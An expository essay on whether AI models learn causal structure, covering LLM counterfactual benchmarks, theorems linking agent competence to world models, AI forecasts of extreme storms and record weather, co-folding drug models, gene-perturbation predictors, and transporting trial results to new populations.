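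Stories are harder to grade. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues asked models to rewrite 2,377 short scenarios as they would have gone if one thing had been different. The leading models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 54 percent. In one story, a professor notices that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Asked what would have happened if he had played classical music, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the sky would have been clear, wrongly treating the music as a cause of the weather.

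In another story, a surgeon sees a broken femur on a scan and schedules an operation. When asked what would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy instead, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the scan to show an intact bone. The researchers count this as a mistake, because intervening on the surgeon's decision leaves the fracture in place. But a surgeon who recommends physiotherapy has usually seen no fracture, and a writer who wanted a believable story might make the same change. The score therefore partly measures how a model interprets a request to rewrite a story.

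### Finding a rule from experiments

The tests with lunches and nonsense words give the model the causal links. But in CausalARC, a set of grid puzzles used in Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli's *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, models have to infer a hidden rule from a few examples. Some tasks asked for the grid that would have resulted from a changed input, and others for a program that carried out the rule. No model did best at everything. Grok 4, for example, was better at predicting grids than at writing programs, while the reverse was true of Gemini 2.5 Flash. So success in one format doesn't guarantee that a model could use the same rule in another. The comparison is rough because each model got only about 60 prompts on the counterfactual task and fewer on the others.

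*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) sets a harder task, in which a language model has to write a complete causal model that a computer can run. Each problem has several variables that are either 0 or 1. Some are starting conditions, and a randomly generated logical rule determines each of the others, for example "Y is 1 unless R is 1". The language model gets tables of results from interventions and has to write a rule for every variable that isn't a starting condition. A program then runs these rules under interventions that weren't in the tables. The results below are for 250 problems in which the language models weren't told the order in which the variables affect each other.

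| System | Rules fit every experiment shown | Rules also right about every new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 12% |
| Conventional search program | 90% | 54% |

GPT-5.4 usually identified most of the causal links, but it got the complete set right in only 28 percent of problems. The language models had to answer in a single response without tools. These scores probably understate what the best systems can do now, because all three models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and a model that can write and run code could carry out a search like the one in the last row.

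The search program found rules that fit all the evidence in 90 percent of problems, yet these rules were often wrong about new interventions. Several sets of rules could fit the same tables, just as formulas A and B fit the same harvests. Batzoglou then took 100 of the problems and added experiments until they ruled out every alternative that models and search programs had found. After that, whenever a language model's rules fit the experiments shown, they were also right about all the new ones. In the remaining failures, the model hadn't found any rules that fit. So a good fit can be strong evidence of structure if someone has chosen the experiments to rule out the alternatives.

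### What low regret implies

An agent might pass any finite set of tests by using shortcuts that happen to work on them. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent can't be relying on such shortcuts if it copes with enough changes to its environment.

In their setting, an agent makes a decision, and its payoff depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls below that of the best possible agent. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what the intervention was. If the agent has zero regret under every intervention in a certain large family, its decisions determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the payoff. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate causal model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.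 Both results hold for almost all environments, in the same sense as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

Decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent bets on whether a wheat field will reach 5.5 tonnes per hectare. We tell it that, with probability q, someone will give the field 90 kilograms of nitrogen, and that otherwise hail will destroy the crop. If p is the chance that the field reaches 5.5 tonnes with 90 kilograms, the overall chance of success is q × p, and the agent should bet on success only if this is above one half. We raise q from 0 until the agent changes its bet. If it does so at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. (If p is below one half, the agent never changes its bet, and we would replace the hail with something that guarantees a good harvest.) We can work out how nitrogen affects the harvest by repeating this with other amounts, even though the agent never stated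 a probability. An agent that relied on formula B would change its bets at the wrong points and lose money.

An agent has to know the effects of interventions to do well under all of them, which isn't very surprising. It is more surprising that the agent's decisions about a single payoff reveal the links between all the variables that affect it, including ones the agent can't observe.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If the training data and whatever else the agent knows don't determine the effects of interventions, no method of training can guarantee low regret under those interventions. A network fitted only to harvests from farmers who all followed the same advice, however large the network, isn't guaranteed to bet well after the government's order. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment.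 To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

The proof assumes that the agent can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and nobody could test all of these. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the outcome that determines its success. This holds for a bet on a harvest but not for driving a car or treating a patient, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result could be extended to such tasks.

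### Either-or goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose actions do change the state of the environment. The environment's rules stay the same across tasks, but the goals vary. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken.

Imagine a robot in a building with a faulty door, which opens with probability P when the robot pushes it and then swings shut. The robot has to push the door 100 times, but its first move, for example turning left or right, must commit it to one of two outcomes. Either the door opens at most r times or it opens more than r times, and the robot achieves its goal if the outcome it chose occurs.

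If the door opens 70 percent of the time, the robot should choose "more than 10" when r is 10 and "at most 95" when r is 95. The better choice changes at about r = 70, the median number of openings. So if we set this goal for every r from 0 to 100 and note where the robot's choice changes, we can estimate P to within about one percentage point.

This works exactly only for a perfect robot. Richens and colleagues describe an imperfect agent by its failure rate δ, which means that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps, or sub-goals, that the agent has to complete in order. For an agent that meets this standard on all goals up to depth n, they proved:

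|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, if the agent always does as well as possible. If δ is 0.5, so that the agent may succeed only half as often as it could, the limit rises to just √(0.5/50), or 0.10.

A mediocre agent reveals so much because a wrong choice still meets its required success rate only when the options have similar chances of success. If the door opens half the time, the chance that it opens more than 60 times in 100 pushes is less than 2 percent. A robot that chose "more than 60" would fall far short of half the best possible success rate. With δ = 0.5, the robot has to choose correctly for every r up to 47 and for every r from 52 upwards. Its choices would therefore give P to within about 0.03 in this example, a smaller error than the general formula allows.

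For rare events, the formula allows much larger errors relative to the event's probability. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error can be as large as 0.014, which is more than P itself. An agent could meet the standard without knowing whether a one-in-a-hundred accident ever happens.

The result does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Suppose one button opens a door 90 percent of the time and another opens it 20 percent of the time. An agent whose goal is to open the door immediately should press the first button, and it should do the same if the figures were 51 and 50 percent. It needs to learn which button is better, but not how likely each one is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices that put no useful limits on the probabilities. Similarly, the Othello networks gained little from distinguishing boards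 with the same legal moves.

### From the theorem to real agents

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can always see the current state. A street map with visible traffic might qualify, but a hospital wouldn't, because doctors can't see most of what is happening in a patient's body. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't cover environments where something irreversible can happen, such as a death.

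Competence at the whole family of goals is an even stronger assumption. The proof uses only a small part of the family, but even that part is large. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. At about 100 either-or goals for each combination, an experimenter would need some 200,000 goals, most of which nobody would want a robot to pursue. Success at useful tasks is much weaker evidence. For example, the taxi network trained on shortest routes was competent at a narrow family of goals but had a poor map.

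Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents they had trained in a random environment of that size. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the formula useless, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small simulated world. An agent can know its environment well and still fail because it plans badly, so failure doesn't show that it lacks a world model.

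The theorem shows that an agent's policy, the rule that determines its action for every situation and goal, contains enough information for an outsider to work out the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to choose its actions. A table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, even though looking up an action involves no prediction. Such a table would be too large to store for a realistic environment, so a network that did equally well would probably have to compute its actions in some more compact way. That is a reasonable assumption, but the theorem doesn't prove it, and testing it requires interventions inside the network.

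Success at new goals also requires less causal knowledge than success in changed environments. Suppose the temperature in a room and the reading on a thermometer always change together. A robot can plan to reach any combination of the two that occurs, even if it doesn't know which one drives the other. If someone jammed the thermometer at 20 degrees, the robot would need to know. Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect agent of the kind in their theorem may lack this knowledge, whereas an agent that meets the conditions of the 2024 theorem must have it.

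### Weaker assumptions, and a limit

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well at every goal with a limit on its average regret. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet and allows agents that choose partly at random. Suppose one option would succeed 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. An agent that picks the worse option in a tenth of its attempts succeeds 66 percent of the time instead of 70. If its average regret is small, it can't make this mistake often, except when the options are almost equally good, so its choices still give an approximate model of the environment with a small average error. But in the environment with 2,000 possible transitions, an average error of 0.02 would still allow an agent to be completely wrong about 40 of them.

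Nayebi also considered agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. Different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so nobody can recover the hidden process from the agent's choices alone. To keep its average regret low, the agent must still distinguish in memory between histories that lead to clearly different predictions, if some goal depends on the difference.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, June 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the agent isn't told which of several environments it is in. For example, two mazes might have an identical fork, with the reward on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent passes a clue on the way. If it chooses correctly at least 90 percent of the time in both mazes, it goes left at least 90 percent of the time in the first and at most 10 percent of the time in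 the second. The fork looks the same in both, so the difference has to come from memory. Some set of memory states must therefore be at least 80 percentage points more likely in one maze than in the other.

To do this, the agent needs to remember only whether to go left or right, so its memory may contain nothing else about the maze. Yamin and colleagues proved that an outsider could decode the effects of the agent's actions from its memory if the memory also contained enough information to estimate the value of each action for a rich set of additional goals. Good performance at the original goals doesn't guarantee that the memory contains this information.

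None of these results extends to counterfactuals. Nayebi proved that exact knowledge of what every action does in every state is generally not enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. The two coin models of a drug show why. They imply the same recovery rates, so an agent that knows only these rates has no reason to act differently under one than under the other. Nayebi notes an exception for environments where each action in a given state has only one possible result.

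## How do scientific AI models do outside their data?

Researchers don't have a complete set of rules for the atmosphere or a living cell, as they do for Othello. But they often know what should happen in a situation outside a model's training data. For example, a drug can't occupy a space that part of a protein already fills. When researchers don't know what should happen, they can withhold real events or laboratory results from the model and test how well it predicts them.

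### Forecasting hurricanes without having seen a strong one

Traditional weather models solve the equations that govern moving air. Most AI weather models contain no such equations. They learn to predict the next six or twelve hours from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet to test whether it could learn from weaker storms to forecast one stronger than any in its data.

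The air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens. Sun and colleagues removed from the training data every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. This cut the data by a quarter. They also made a control set of the same size that kept all the strong storms. A third set left out strong storms only in the western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of the network on each of these four sets and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5.

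The networks with the full data forecast the strength of these storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. The control networks did about equally well, so having a quarter less data was not itself a problem. But the networks that had never seen a strong tropical storm hardly ever predicted a pressure below 980. When a forecast began after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988, they predicted that the storm would weaken. They predicted this for Hurricane Lee in 2023, but its winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. Anyone relying on their forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, with no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

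Ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones, and the paths of the strongest cyclones.

Their training data included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Such storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean was more useful. Networks trained without any from the western Pacific still predicted that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of them did about as well as networks trained on the full data. This is surprising because the input indirectly includes information about location, so a network could have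 learned separate rules for each ocean. The networks seem to have learned something about strong tropical storms that holds in both oceans.

Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind circling a tropical cyclone has a speed V at which the inward push from the pressure difference balances the outward effects of rotation:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

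Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, and f depends on the latitude. The ERA5 storms obey this law, but within about 200 kilometres of the centre the forecasts did not. Networks trained on the full data followed it no better than those trained without strong storms, so a network can forecast a storm's strength fairly well even when its forecasts break one of the main laws that govern storms.

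The experiment used only one model, which the researchers chose partly because it took little compute to train. They expected other AI weather models to have the same limitation, because those models learn in much the same way, but didn't test this.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, tested newer AI models on a storm that hit Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, while the most in the training data for that area was 33. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres, but FuXi predicted less than 33. The training data contained many storms elsewhere that worked the same way and brought as much rain or more. The researchers think GraphCast and AIFS learned from these storms, and they found no evidence that the models had extrapolated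 from weaker rain around Dubai. Their explanation is less certain than the FourCastNet result because they didn't retrain the models from scratch without the similar storms.

### Does a missed record show a failure to extrapolate?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a much larger set of unprecedented events. It counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it was beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records and tens of thousands of records for cold and wind, though a single heatwave could produce many.

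GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate overall than HRES, the leading European physics-based model, for most forecasts of temperature and wind. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES was more accurate than both of them and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

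Two studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. The AI models in the comparison each gave a single forecast, and their training rewarded them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that under certain conditions the temperature follows a bell curve around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is always 38°C. If the old record is 40°C, this forecast will be at least 2 degrees too low whenever the temperature breaks the record, and at least 4 degrees too low whenever it breaks the record by 2 degrees or more. The error grows with the size of the new record, even though no other single forecast would do better on average. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes predicts 41°C or 42°C.

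Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by also comparing the models on cases where the forecast, rather than the actual weather, exceeded the record. HRES still did better. But they expected AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble with records, and the newer studies found that these models did not have that trouble with record heat.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google models with the European physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts, on heat in 2022. The Google models also produce dozens of forecasts at a time. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45 percent of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, against 9 to 21 percent for the AI models. A simple statistical correction brought the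 physics-based figure down to 9 to 16 percent, so many of its misses came from easily fixed errors. The AI models still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found that four AI ensembles' advantage over a physics-based ensemble in forecasting heat grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. In two-day forecasts, the AI models' errors were 18 to 34 percent smaller at the record itself and 55 to 62 percent smaller at two standard deviations beyond it. This is limited evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 cases of actual heat were that extreme and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble gave such heat about eight times the probability it should have. The results for cold are better evidence of skill on the records themselves, because all four AI models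 had smaller errors on the events that happened at two standard deviations beyond the record. For wind, the results were mixed, and one small AI model was worse throughout.

Which events count as records also depends on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases in 2022 using ERA5 and 795,818 using the starting conditions of HRES forecasts, but only 317,268 cases were in both sets. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records when judged against ERA5, but larger errors when judged against HRES's starting conditions. In a more independent check against weather stations, 50 to 52 percent of heat records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble.

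So it is no longer true that AI models generally fail on record heat. But the newer studies don't show that these models can extrapolate in the way FourCastNet couldn't. A record July temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on global data has examples from both cities. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation.

### Why the same kind of model wins the hurricane season

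Google DeepMind's hurricane model has had two very successful seasons. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, up to September 6, the model predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days. In October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would move towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there as a Category 2 hurricane.

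These forecasts were made before anyone knew what the storms would do, so nobody could have tuned the model to the answers. They are still compatible with Sun and colleagues' findings. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the winds around it, which can be ordinary even when the storm isn't. Even the FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms predicted the paths of the strongest ones about as well as the other networks did. They failed to predict strength, and DeepMind's model also loses its lead on strength. Lowry reports that its strength forecasts in 2026 were only about as good as the official ones, and that a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better.

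The training data for DeepMind's model also included many strong storms. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained the model on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. Before each test year, they retrained it on all the data up to the previous December. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European physics-based ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were about 4 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model.

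Alet and colleagues say that these results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. They attribute the results partly to the cyclone database, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a network needs examples of strong storms. For comparison, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested a related DeepMind model that learned only from global weather data. They found that it forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated their peak winds. In its forecasts, low pressure was still linked to strong wind almost as closely as in the reference data, with a rank correlation of −0.83 against −0.88.

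A hurricane season mostly tests a model on new storms of familiar kinds. It would severely test extrapolation if a cyclone grew stronger than any in the model's training data, including those from other oceans. Researchers could also repeat the removal experiment with a 2026 model to see whether training on a range of outcomes helps with storms of unseen strength. People still make the official forecasts, as eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports. Lowry notes that DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were more accurate overall but jumped around at first, while the official forecasts shifted steadily in the right direction.

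### Drugs that should no longer fit

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 use the protein's amino acid sequence and the drug's chemical structure to predict how the two will be arranged together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the drug within 2 ångströms (about the width of an atom) of its true position in 80.5 percent of cases on a standard benchmark. When the model was also given the location of the pocket, it succeeded in 93.2 percent.

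A model could get these scores by learning how atoms attract and repel each other, or by recognising that a protein resembles one in its training data and putting the drug where drugs usually go in such proteins. The two methods give the same answer for familiar proteins, much as formulas A and B do for wheat fields whose farmers follow the advice.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters and colleagues (2025) changed amino acids in the protein's binding pocket and ran the models again. If a positively charged amino acid holds a negatively charged part of the drug in place, swapping it for a negatively charged one should push the drug away. Swapping small amino acids for bulky ones can fill the pocket so that nothing else fits. The researchers also altered chemical groups on the drugs. They compared each new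 prediction with the one for the unaltered protein and drug.

The models tended to keep the drug in its original position, even where the charges or the lack of space made this clearly unfavourable. They sometimes moved it part of the way out, which Masters and colleagues describe as a partial capacity to adapt.

The results are strong evidence that the models rely partly on familiar arrangements. They are weaker evidence that the models have learned no physics, because a co-folding model must give the drug a position even when the drug wouldn't bind, and the usual pocket is then a reasonable guess. The model has also had little chance to learn what happens without binding, since databases of protein structures mostly record drugs and proteins that did bind. These limits don't explain predictions in which atoms overlap, because no such arrangement can exist.

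The right answer is also less certain in some cases than in others. Chemists can be sure that a drug won't fit in a full pocket, but less sure how losing a single charge affects binding. Changing many amino acids at once may alter the shape of the whole protein. Measuring whether the drug still binds to some of the altered proteins would settle the doubtful cases.

A model with poor physics may still be useful. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* recounts tests of AlphaFold 2, an earlier model that predicts the protein's structure without the drug. For known complexes, its structures led to less accurate drug positions than experimental structures did. But when researchers used each kind of structure to search for new molecules that bind, they found about as many, of similar quality.

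### Cells with a gene switched off

Biologists can switch off a gene in a cell, or make it more active, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, or about 200 million possible pairs, so no laboratory could test every combination. Developers have therefore trained foundation models on the gene activity of millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

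*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple methods for predicting what happens when an experimenter changes one or two genes. None of the seven models did better than the simple methods.

For changes to two genes, the natural baseline is to add up their separate effects. If changing gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 3 units, and changing gene B lowers it by 1, the additive prediction for changing both is a rise of 2. This method can't predict an interaction, where the effect of changing both genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. A model that had learned how genes regulate each other should therefore beat the additive baseline where interactions are strong.

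Addition is no use for a gene that nobody has changed before. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives the formula for a linear baseline from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, which its developers adopted for their own tests. For the activity of gene i after a change to gene j, it amounts to:

prediction = gᵢ W pⱼ + b

Here gᵢ and pⱼ are lists of numbers that describe the two genes, W is a table of weights fitted to past experiments, and b is a constant. If gene j's description is similar to that of a gene researchers have already changed, the formula predicts a similar effect.

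Earlier tests had made deep learning look better, partly because they used weaker baselines. In 2023, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared a deep learning model called GEARS with another deep learning model, a method that infers a network of links between genes and passes the effects of a change along it, and the assumption that nothing changes. GEARS did best. But the assumption that nothing changes is easy to beat if cells respond similarly to many different genetic changes, for instance because all of them cause stress.

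*Systema* tested this with an even simpler method, which averages all the altered cells in the training data and predicts that average for every new gene. Across ten datasets, baselines of this kind did about as well as GEARS and two other deep learning models.

The choice of metric can hide the problem. Suppose that changing almost any gene shifts the activity of four others by (4, −4, 2, −2) on average, and that changing one particular gene shifts them by (5, −4, 1, −2). The correlation between these two lists is 0.98, so a model that always predicts the average seems nearly perfect. Subtracting the average from both the true effect and the prediction leaves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), which shows that the model predicts nothing specific to this gene.

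Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method beat the leading deep learning models. But researchers haven't settled which metrics are fair. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that foundation models do better on some metrics in more recent benchmarks, and describes the question as open. It recommends choosing a metric that suits the intended use. Someone looking for the few genes that respond most strongly to a drug, for example, may not care about the average error over thousands of others.

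Simple methods have continued to do well on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known treatment. According to *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, a method without a neural network equalled or beat deep learning models on this task across four datasets.

The training data may be a large part of the explanation. Geneformer and scGPT, two of the best-known foundation models for cells, first learned from data on unaltered cells. Researchers can simulate switching off a gene by setting its activity to zero in the input. But a gene that is active in nerve cells may be silent in liver cells, so the model may predict what a different type of cell looks like instead of what the same cell would do without the gene. Cell type would then be a confounder, and the prediction would reflect seeing rather than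 doing. Further training on data from experiments that alter genes can help, and *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* presents a model built around such data.

A model that only ties with the additive baseline may still have learned something about how genes interact. If interactions are rare, or the measurements are too noisy to reveal them, even a perfect model would barely beat simple addition. Researchers can check whether a better score is possible by running the same experiment twice. If the first run predicts the second much better than the baseline does, a better model could beat the baseline.

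### What a failure leaves open

All these tests need a change, a way of knowing the right answer, and something to compare the model with.

| | What is new to the model | Source of the right answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | Storms of a strength missing from its training data | Storms that happened | The same network with other data removed |
| Drug binding | An altered pocket or drug | Known chemistry | The unaltered pair |
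| Gene changes | Genes or pairs not changed in its training data | Laboratory measurements | Averages, sums and linear formulas |

A model can fail one of these tests even if it has learned some of the world's structure. Many functions fit cyclone records that stop at Category 2 equally well, just as many fit harvest records that stop at 100 kilograms of nitrogen. FourCastNet's inductive bias led it to a function that was wrong about stronger storms, but that function could still correctly relate winds, pressure and the paths of storms.

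Smaller steps would make the failures more informative. Sun and colleagues could remove only the Category 5 storms from the training data, then Category 4 as well, and see how far beyond that data the network still predicts well. With proteins, researchers could change one amino acid at a time and measure how strongly the drug still binds. A model that had learned some physics should start to move the drug at about the point where the real binding weakens. A model that had memorised the drug's position would leave it there until the protein differed too much from those in its training data.

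## When does a result carry over to a new setting?

An experiment measures an effect in the people, animals or fields that took part in it. Applying the result anywhere else is extrapolation, like forecasting a Category 5 storm from weaker ones. For example, aflatoxins, poisons from mould on stored food, cause cancer in rats, but researchers didn't find this effect in mice. Researchers can't ethically feed aflatoxins to people to find out which animal better predicts the effect in humans.

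The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that humans respond to aflatoxins as rats do, we seem to need to know how aflatoxins affect humans, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need to study rats. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes Steel's solution, which is to compare the species only at the steps where they are likely to differ. The most informative steps are late ones that every effect of the poison must pass through, because an important earlier difference would show up there too.

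The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is similar in mice, rats and humans, but the second makes the poison harmless much more effectively in mice than in rats or humans. In rats, the remaining poison bound to DNA and caused a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in a dish. Rats were therefore a better guide to humans than mice were, and researchers could conclude this without following people from exposure to cancer.

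This case was easier than most because, as *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) points out, many people had already eaten aflatoxins and developed liver cancer, so the question was whether the poison or hepatitis B was to blame. Governments usually want to know about something that nobody in the target population has tried. Free bed nets may reduce malaria in one country, but people in another might use them for fishing. If nobody there has received a net, existing records can't show how people would use one, and handing out nets to find out would be the experiment that the extrapolation was meant to replace. Khosrowi suggests checking parts of the process separately, such as by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people how they would use the nets. People may misjudge or misreport what they would do, but their answers could still reveal an important difference.

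### Reweighting a trial

Sometimes we need only one fact about the target population to carry a result over, such as the share of people who are young. Suppose a treatment adds 10 points to a health score for young people and 2 points for old people. The average effect in a trial where 80 percent of the participants are young will be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 points. In a target population where 30 percent are young, we should expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 points.

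Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when this calculation is valid. Let P stand for probabilities in the trial population and P* for those in the target, and let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The derivation is like that of the adjustment formula for confounders, but the key assumption is now that people of the same age respond in the same way in both places. The result is the transport formula:

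P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The trial gives P(y | do(x), z), and a census of the target can give P*(z).

To keep track of the assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim start with a causal diagram that both populations share. They add a square with an arrow to each variable whose causes may work differently in the target. In this example, a square points to age, because something has made the target population older. No square points to the outcome, because people of the same age are assumed to respond alike. If every variable had a square, we could learn nothing about the target from the trial. For cases in between, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a valid formula whenever the diagram allows one.

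### How reweighting goes wrong

Suppose neither study recorded ages, but both recorded who owns a smartphone. In the trial population, 90 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old own one. Owners are mostly young and gain 9.2 points on average, while the others gain 5.2. Only 55 percent of the target population owns a smartphone, so reweighting by ownership gives an average gain of 0.55 × 9.2 + 0.45 × 5.2 = 7.4 points.

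If smartphone ownership is lower because only 30 percent of the target population is young, the true effect is 4.4. If the target population has the same ages as the trial but phones are more expensive there, the true effect is 8.4, which is the trial's average, so no reweighting is needed. The ownership data are the same in both cases, so we need to know why ownership differs. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point using language skill instead of smartphone ownership.

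Like the adjustment formula, this one fails if the treatment changes z, as when z is cholesterol in a trial of a heart drug. The general population's cholesterol levels are then the wrong weights, because the drug would alter them.

If the trial had no old participants, the average effect in the target would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × e, where e is the unknown effect on old people. If we know that e is between 0 and 10, the average effect must be between 3 and 10. Park and Lee derive bounds like these for more complicated diagrams and use them to drop options that can't be the best. In this example, a rival treatment known to add only 2 points in the target wouldn't be worth trying.

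A changed mechanism is harder to notice. If most old people in the target already take a medicine that blocks the treatment, the true effect is close to 3 points, but we would still predict 4.4 from a census of ages. In Khosrowi's education example, extra tutoring may make schooling more effective in one place but less effective in another, because classmates there look down on pupils who need it. Adjusting for the number of pupils with tutors would then move the estimate in the wrong direction.

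### Does a trial's result travel by itself?

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that random assignment doesn't show whether a result will carry over to a new setting. It gives an unbiased estimate for the people in the trial, but it doesn't reveal why the treatment worked. Most treatments also need what Deaton and Cartwright call support factors, which may be missing elsewhere. A bed net, for instance, needs somewhere to hang and someone willing to sleep under it. Khosrowi credits them with suggesting that reweighting is useful only if such factors work the same way in both settings.

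The economist Guido Imbens replied to an earlier version of Deaton's criticism, arguing that policymakers should take a credible estimate seriously even if it comes from a limited population. Pearl and Bareinboim think that researchers who write about whether results transfer prefer to list threats to a result rather than state the conditions under which it would transfer, because stating those conditions invites criticism.

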